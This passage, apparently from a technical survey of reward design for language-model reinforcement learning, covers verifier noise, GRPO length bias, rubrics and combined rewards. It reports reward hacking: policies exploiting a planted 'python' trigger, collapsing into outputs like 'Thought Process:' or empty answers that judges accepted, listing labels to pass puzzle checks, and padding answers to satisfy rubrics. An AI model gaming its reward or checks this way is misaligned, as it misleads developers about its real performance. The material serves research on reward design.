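Suppose a verifier makes its mistakes at random. The average reward for a correct answer is then 1 minus the false-negative rate, and the average reward for a wrong answer is the false-positive rate. The difference between them is the useful part of the signal:

signal = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

A verifier that accepts 86% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones keeps 85% of the signal, which is the difference between the two rates, so learning is slower but goes in the right direction. If the difference is zero, the reward carries no information. If it is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones, and the policy gets worse.

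Some experiments agree surprisingly well with the formula. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

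Errors that follow a pattern can be much worse, because the policy can learn the pattern. In another experiment from the survey, on artificial arithmetic tasks, researchers made the verifier accept any answer containing the word "python". Final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. Writing "python" always earned full reward, so the policy gained nothing more by doing the arithmetic. When writing the word worked only half the time, the policy didn't adopt it, presumably because solving the problems earned more reward.

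The same thing happens with errors that nobody planted. After one policy was trained against a language model judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

This resembles the way a policy exploits a reward model's length bias, but most errors by rule-based verifiers are false negatives, which deny reward to correct answers. These errors are harmful, but the policy can't exploit them. In one study, correcting them raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

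Even false positives do little damage if the policy can't learn to exploit them. When researchers trained a policy on Python problems with incomplete tests, the tests inflated its training reward by about 8 points but barely changed its accuracy on new problems.

The evidence on training is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. At least one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21 points on a mathematics test when the rewards were completely random, compared with 29 points when they were correct. Researchers disagree about why. One possibility is that the model had seen the test during its original training, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given only the first 60% of each. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards, or got worse. Because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves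 even with random rewards, it is poorly suited to measuring how much errors in the reward matter.

### Why answers can grow when only correctness pays

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, wrote increasingly long answers during training, although its reward had no term for length. This happened partly because longer reasoning helps on hard problems, where a policy that tries a second method or checks its arithmetic is correct more often. If the longer answers in a group tend to be correct, they get positive advantages, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

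Liu, Chen and colleagues found a second cause in GRPO's own formula. The algorithm averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers, which has the effect of dividing the advantage by the answer's length:

weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

In the group with six correct answers out of eight, the weights are as follows.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
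|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.58 | +0.0058 | +0.00058 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | −0.0173 | −0.00173 |

A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 100-token one gets. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones and, for the same reason, shorter answers among the correct ones. Whether answers grow overall depends on whether wrong or correct answers are more common, so a hard set of questions pushes towards longer answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that this pressure lasts until the policy can solve most of the questions.

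The proposed remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a fixed constant instead of the answer's length and drops the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a small model with each method on competition mathematics. At first, answers grew along with the reward under both methods, so the averaging can't be the whole cause. Later, when the reward rose more slowly, only GRPO's answers kept growing. On test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

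The researchers found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. *VL Norm* (2025) explains that the division makes training more stable by stopping a few very long answers from dominating an update.

Later work supports parts of this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated some of its experiments with the corrected formula and found the same performance trends, which suggests the flaw affects length more than accuracy. According to *λ-GRPO* (2025), Dr. GRPO and similar changes remove only part of the length bias.

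Answers don't always grow longer during training, though. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) used the same algorithm to train a model that handles images and text on different datasets. The model's answers became longer when the data included a set of mathematics problems and shrank drastically when it didn't. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO reduced the answers to almost nothing because the model could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning.

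Answers can also grow on questions that the policy has already mastered. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tracked a fixed set of test questions that it answered correctly at least 87.5% of the time. Accuracy on these questions stayed about the same while the answers kept growing. After 400 steps, the answers were 40% to 45% longer than the shortest average length at which the model had met the same standard. The extra text contained more second thoughts and repeated phrases.

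This can happen because the advantages are zero once every answer to an easy question is correct. The question then no longer affects training, so nothing keeps its answers at their current length. Hard questions still change the model's parameters, which it also uses to answer easy questions. When Wan and colleagues trained only on hard questions, the excess rose to between 50% and 58%.

Their remedy adds a second training signal for solved questions, which pulls the policy towards a slowly updated average of its earlier versions. This cut the excess from 19% to slightly below zero on reasoning problems, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The correctness check alone couldn't have done this, because it gives short and long correct answers the same score.

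### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A model might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, an invalid method that happens to give the correct answer, 1/4. A verifier that checks only the final answer would give this response full reward, and GRPO would then apply the positive advantage to every token, including those that cross out the sixes. Varied questions help, because training will discourage the method on fractions where it gives the wrong answer, but flawed methods that usually give the right answer are more likely to survive.

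*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) describes training a model to find the longest increasing subsequence, the longest sequence of rising numbers that can be picked from a list in order. With a reward for the answer alone, the model's responses quickly became short. With an extra reward for format, they stayed long, and nearly all of them contained Python code, compared with 35% before training. But the model didn't work through the code to reach its answer. Both versions ended up about equally accurate, and the paper concludes that they probably relied on similar shortcuts.

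A model can also pass a check meant to test understanding by taking a shortcut. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which a model had to work out a general rule from examples. The verifier tested only whether the rule gave the examples the right labels. Models trained with RLVR often just listed the labels, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. A stricter verifier closed this loophole.

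Whether a correct answer with faulty reasoning is a false positive depends on what the developer wanted to reward. Someone who needs only the value of a sum may not care how the model got it. But a maths tutor has to get the steps right, and so does a model whose users read its reasoning to decide whether to trust the result.

Scoring each step is the obvious response, but it usually requires a learned model, which brings back learned biases. In one study from the survey, a policy lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a step-scoring model when researchers rephrased its answers, so much of the gain had come from wording. In another, using such a model as the main reward reduced a small policy's accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%.

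A proof checker such as Lean doesn't rely on a learned model, but it only checks a proof of the formal statement it is given. Someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and a mistranslation can make a false answer provable. When one system translated answers automatically and then proved them, about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

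## Choosing between comparisons and checks, and combining them

Verifiers make mistakes too, so the choice between comparisons and checks depends on the task. A developer needs to know whether correctness can be checked, how often the check is wrong, how many pairs would be mixed, and whether users care about qualities that no check measures.

### Four tasks

| Task | What a check can settle | What it misses | Suitable reward |
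|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answer | The final number | The quality of the working | A verifier |
| Program with partial tests | Whether it passes those tests | Untested behaviour, readability | Tests, then comparisons of programs that pass |
| Image description | Whether it names certain objects | Invented details, and which details matter | Comparisons, plus checks of known facts |
| Legal memo | Whether citations exist and dates are right | The strength of the argument | Checks as a condition, then lawyers' comparisons or a list of criteria |

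Mathematics answers are the easiest case. If the policy is right 60% of the time, 48% of its pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer, but annotators would have to solve the problems to label them. A rule can label them at almost no cost. It mostly errs by rejecting correct answers in unusual notation, and better code can reduce these errors. If nobody reads the working, a preference label adds little.

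For the program, suppose that 70% of the policy's programs work and that the tests catch 80% of the broken ones. About 8% of the programs that pass are still broken, and one in seven pairs of passing programs has one that works and one that doesn't. Annotators could catch some of the broken ones, but the developers who judged CodePrefBench's short exercises picked the working program only about three quarters of the time. More tests are probably a better use of the money for finding broken programs, while comparisons make more sense for judging readability.

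A long image description is rarely entirely right or wrong, and the more useful of two descriptions may still contain a small error. Annotators are well placed to compare them because they can see the image and don't have to look anything up. They can also notice when a description lists every object on the desk but leaves out the warning sign on the wall.

A made-up case in a legal memo makes the rest of the work useless, so it makes sense to check the citations before rewarding anything else. Lawyers should judge whether the argument is persuasive. A reference answer doesn't reliably help with that judgment, as the drafting tasks in the Chinese legal benchmark showed.

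### When a verifier costs less

Suppose a verifier costs F to build and v each time it runs, and a preference label costs c per pair. After n uses the verifier has cost F + vn and the labels have cost cn. The two are equal at

n = F / (c − v)

If an engineer paid $60 an hour needs half an hour to write tests for each of 1,000 programming problems, F is $30,000. The example also assumes that running the tests costs a tenth of a cent and that a label costs $6.10, the CodePrefBench estimate for three developers.

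| Assumptions | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| As above | 4,900 uses |
| Six more engineers each spend half an hour auditing every problem | 34,400 uses |
| No audit, but a language model labels pairs for 6 cents | 508,000 uses |

If the policy writes eight answers to each problem, one pass through the set runs the tests 8,000 times. Tests become cheaper than human labels before the first pass ends, or during the fifth if the developer also pays for the audit. They take about 64 passes to become cheaper than a language model's labels, so the argument for choosing tests over those labels depends more on accuracy than on price.

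A label compares two answers, while a check marks only one, but the formula counts them as equal. It takes two checks to learn which answer in a mixed pair is correct, and if both answers in a pair pass, the checks don't rank them. But checking a group of eight answers, six of them correct, separates 12 mixed pairs. A citation checker that cost $20,000 would break even after about 100 uses against a lawyer who charges $200 to compare two memos, but it would only check the citations, not compare the memos.

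Once trained, a reward model can score millions of answers without further labelling, so n should be the number of labels the developer would buy, not the number of answers the policy writes. The 18,000 or so comparisons behind the WebGPT reward model would cost about $110,000 at $6.10 each, well above the cost of the tests. A developer who needed only 3,000 labels would pay $18,300, less than the tests would cost.

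### Putting correctness first

A developer who wants correct answers that are also readable can combine the two signals:

R = correct + e · style

Here "correct" is 1 or 0 from the verifier, "style" is a score between 0 and 1 from a reward model or another judge, and e is less than 1. A correct answer gets at least 1 and a wrong one gets at most e, so no wrong answer can outrank a correct one.

An unrestricted sum can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose a reward model gives a plain correct answer 0.5 and a polished wrong one 2.0. Adding 1 for correctness gives totals of 1.5 and 2.0, so the wrong answer scores higher. If the developer first maps the two style scores into the range from 0 to 1, for example to 0.2 and 0.9, and then multiplies them by e = 0.3, the totals are 1.06 for the correct answer and 0.27 for the wrong one.

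The limit on e fixes the order of the rewards but not how strongly they affect training. When all eight answers in a GRPO group are correct, subtracting the mean cancels the 1s and leaves only the style differences, each multiplied by e. The standard deviation is also proportional to e, so dividing by it cancels e, and a bonus of 0.01 influences that group as strongly as a bonus of 0.3. The same happens when all eight answers are wrong, and the policy then learns to write more polished wrong answers. Giving the bonus only to correct answers prevents this, and omitting the division by the standard deviation keeps the influence of a small bonus small.

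The guarantee also depends on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier rejects a correct answer because of its notation, that answer cannot rank above an accepted one, however high its style score.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) applies this idea by confining the reward model's scores to separate ranges for answers the verifier accepted and answers it rejected. In groups containing both kinds, the chance that the reward model scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one averaged 79%, with a median of 92%. But in about a fifth of the groups the chance was 70% or lower, and there simply adding the reward model's score to the verifier's could easily have rewarded the wrong answers.

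*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) applies a similar limit to scores for individual steps. A step's reward can't be positive if the final answer is wrong, or negative if the answer is right. Without this limit, combining the step scores with the final result made training severely unstable.

### Rewarding brevity only among correct answers

Because a penalty on every token can damage accuracy, several groups have rewarded brevity only when the answer is correct.

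In *Think When You Need*, Yang, Lin and Yu (2025) score answers by comparing every pair in a group. If one answer is correct and the other is wrong, the correct one gains α points and the wrong one loses α points. If both are correct, the shorter gains one point and the longer loses one. If both are wrong, neither score changes, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short.

Suppose two of eight answers are wrong and α is 5. The wrong answers get −30 each, the longest correct answer gets 5, and the shortest gets 15. If α were only 0.5, the wrong answers would get −3 and the longest correct one −4, so brevity would outweigh correctness. Yang and colleagues require α to be greater than (N − 2)/2, where N is the number of answers, or above 3 for a group of eight. Every correct answer then scores higher than every wrong answer, even one from another group. GRPO compares answers only within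 a group, so an α above (N − 2)/N, or 0.75 for a group of eight, is enough.

In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) give correct answers a bonus that falls linearly with length, from the shortest to the longest. Reasoning models rarely write short answers on their own, so the researchers also cut some attempts off partway and told the model to answer immediately. In a preliminary test on MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter model that was stopped after three quarters of its reasoning still correctly answered over 90% of the problems it had originally solved. When stopped after a quarter, it still answered nearly half of them correctly.

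In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the bonus only to problems the policy usually solves. Without the bonus, the policy often learns nothing from such problems. When the researchers sampled eight answers to every problem in two popular training sets, only 47% of the problems in one and 27% in the other produced both correct and wrong answers.

The table compares each method with training that lacked the brevity reward. Accuracy is an average over four or five sets of mathematics problems.

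| Method and model size | Accuracy without | With | Tokens without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 49.4% | 49.8% | 4,137 | 2,879 |
| Han and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 61.1% | 63.3% | 3,822 | 2,710 |
| Han and colleagues, 7 billion | 76.0% | 75.2% | 3,405 | 2,999 |
| Mu and colleagues, 1.5 billion, 4,096-token training limit | 62.6% | 60.8% | 5,597 | 4,839 |

All four became shorter, and two lost some accuracy. Some individual results changed more than the averages. Han and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.1% on school mathematics, compared with 90.1% for the version trained without the bonus or the shortened attempts. Mu and colleagues' model fell from 87.6% to 83.6% on MATH-500, although they had chosen the version with the shortest answers among those that lost no more than a point of accuracy on 200 validation problems. Ranking every correct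 answer above every wrong one evidently doesn't guarantee that the policy stays as accurate, perhaps because behavior it learns on easy problems carries over to hard ones.

Some of these comparisons change more than the reward. When Han and colleagues left out the shortened attempts, or always cut at the same point, their method did worse, so the bonus alone doesn't explain the results. They also tried training for brevity with DPO pairs, using the shortest correct answer as the chosen one and the longest as the rejected one. This made answers somewhat shorter than the original models' but lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points for the small model and 1.1 for the larger one.

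Yang and colleagues extended their method to general requests without ground truth. The answer that DeepSeek-R1 judged better got 5 points, plus a bonus if it was also shorter. A bonus of 3 cut the model's reasoning to almost nothing, while a bonus of 1 shortened it more gradually and produced answers that DeepSeek-R1 judged better. Because DeepSeek-R1 supplied both the rewards and the final verdicts, this is weak evidence that people would prefer those answers too.

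Other designs don't penalise answers of normal length. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), a correct answer gets its full reward up to a length threshold, beyond which the reward gradually falls, and a wrong answer gets nothing. One training run in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) instead took up to 0.25 points off answers longer than 32,768 tokens, but only if their reward was no better than the group's average. Late in the run, the developers added a small reward for relative length.

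### Adding checks to a preference score

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, start from a preference reward model and add checks of facts and of explicit instructions:

reward = preference score + factuality score + instruction score

A language model selects the checks that the request needs. The fact checker finds claims on which two answers differ, gathers evidence about them, and scores each answer. Checking only the differences saves a lot of work. If one answer dates the Moon landing to 20 July and the other to 21 July, the checker needs to look up the date but not the spacecraft's name. For instructions such as a word limit, a model writes a short program that tests whether the answer complies.

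The average score across three sets of answer pairs rose from 56.5% with the preference model alone to 72.5% when GPT-4o mini ran the checks. The researchers then replaced each checker with a single overall score from the same language model.

| System | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Instructions with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkers | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| No fact checker | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
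| No instruction checker | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Neither | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |

Each checker helped mainly on the kind of task it was built for, so the gain didn't come just from adding another model's opinion. The quality of the checker also matters. With Llama-3-8B instead of GPT-4o mini, accuracy on JudgeBench's knowledge questions was 52.9%, barely above the preference model's 51.9%. Using a search engine instead of the model's own memory slightly lowered the overall score, possibly because the results contained irrelevant material. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 69.1% overall on its own.

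The researchers also built DPO training pairs from a small model's own answers. Before training, the model answered 54.8% of TriviaQA's factual questions correctly. Training on pairs chosen by the preference model alone lowered this to 51.6%, while pairs chosen by the combined reward, which adds checks, raised it to 55.3%. On instructions that a program can check, the model's score rose from 43.3% to 52.7% with preferences alone and to 58.2% with the combined reward. The TriviaQA differences are only a few points, and all these results come from one small model.

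The total is a sum with every weight set to 1, so a high preference score could outweigh a failed fact check if the preference model's scores have a wide enough range. The fact checker is also a language model and can be wrong.

### Rubrics for partly checkable tasks

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer to a particular request. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), Weng, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 write a rubric for each prompt before training began. A smaller model then marked every answer on each criterion as yes (1), partly (0.5) or no (0). For example, a rubric for a legal memo might give weight 3 to the right filing deadline, 2 to the leading case and 1 to putting the recommendation first. A memo that has the right deadline, refers vaguely to the case and leaves the recommendation until late scores (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6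 = 0.67.

The reward averages this score with a holistic score for the whole answer. If the prompt sets explicit limits on things like length or format, the average also includes the share of those limits that the answer meets, as checked by a program. Because the reward is an average, it doesn't put correctness first. With equal weights, a memo that breaks every explicit limit can still get up to two thirds of the full reward.

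Weng and colleagues compared rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter model with each one and keeping everything else the same. In the instruction test, code can check whether the model followed the instructions, while judges score the writing test.

| Reward | Following instructions | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork preference reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
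| Holistic score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and holistic score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, holistic score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The preference reward model improved writing about as much as the rubric did, but it didn't improve instruction following. Adding code checks to the rubric and the holistic score raised instruction following by 3.5 points. The checks covered only surface features such as length, keywords and format, and couldn't check facts.

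Rubrics alone don't reliably identify factually correct answers either. On RewardBench 2's factual questions, scoring by rubric alone picked out the right answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the holistic score and 79.7% for the two combined. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics from the prompts without reference answers, so a criterion may require the correct date without stating it.

Length bias can also return through a rubric. If each extra point in an answer can satisfy another criterion, the policy learns to cover more points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training with rubrics raised the coverage of science answers from 51.8 to 62.9, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons. But at most 1% of those preferred answers passed a test for redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna,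 judged that the extra material wasn't worth the length. Two strong judges can therefore disagree about whether the same training improved a model, and neither verdict shows what a reader would want.

### How published recipes divide the work

Most developers who publish their methods use rewards from both comparisons and checks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) divides them by task. Rules check logic, code and explicit instructions. A language model verifies answers to science and mathematics questions, and in the developers' tests it did 2% better on average than a popular rule-based verifier. For everything else, a reward model trained on preference pairs compares each answer with a fixed reference. This reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a preference, and during its training another model lowers its reward if it reaches the right preference through faulty reasoning.

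NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that reasons about two answers, scores both and ranks them. The developers trained it with GRPO on data that included human preferences, and rewarded it when its ranking and scores matched the labels, so people's choices were treated as correct answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of reward model to compare every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt, and adds a bonus for concise answers that are good enough.

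*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training first with verifiable rewards, then on software engineering, and finally in a separate RLHF stage to improve how the model interacts with people. Two months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a single stage with verifiable rewards for mathematics, code, chat, safety and general usability. Most chat has no answer key, so "verifiable" here presumably includes some judgements by models.

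*Olmo 3* (2025) reverses the order, training on preference pairs with DPO before using verifiable rewards. This worked better than skipping the DPO stage. Training the model to imitate only the chosen answers made it worse on every test, so the benefit came from the contrast with the rejected answers. This is evidence for training on pairs, but it doesn't show that people have to label them.

More developers are using rubrics too. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe similar methods. For example, GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and coherence, and DeepSeek-V4 uses rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify. But developers often document these practices only in part, so outsiders can't tell how much human labelling they still involve.

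### What human comparisons still add

Verifiers' good results come largely from tasks that suit them. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that most of its examples were chosen partly because a program could check them, and that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

Comparisons are most useful for judging helpfulness when correctness is already settled. A developer can run the verifier first and ask people to compare only the answers that passed. Annotators can then concentrate on whether a program is readable or an explanation is clear. If the answers in each pair are also about equally long, a model can't learn a preference for length from the labels.

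People's comparisons can also improve the automatic judges. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used these comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics for research reports. Training with these rubrics produced better reports than training with general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5.

Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, used human comparisons to choose between three language-model judges that scored how insightful a chart and its commentary were. The judges' instructions ranged from easy to harsh. Four people with experience in data analysis compared five reports for each judge. The harsh judge matched their rankings best on both datasets, with a Kendall's τ of 0.55 on the first and 0.65 on the second. A τ of 0.55 means that the judge and a person put about 78% of pairs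 in the same order. With only five reports per judge, the margin of error is wide, and the easy judge scored 0.55 on the second dataset.

A similar comparison can test a verifier. The developer takes answers from before and after training, keeps only those that pass the check, and asks people which they prefer. If they consistently prefer the older ones, the training has damaged something that the check doesn't measure.
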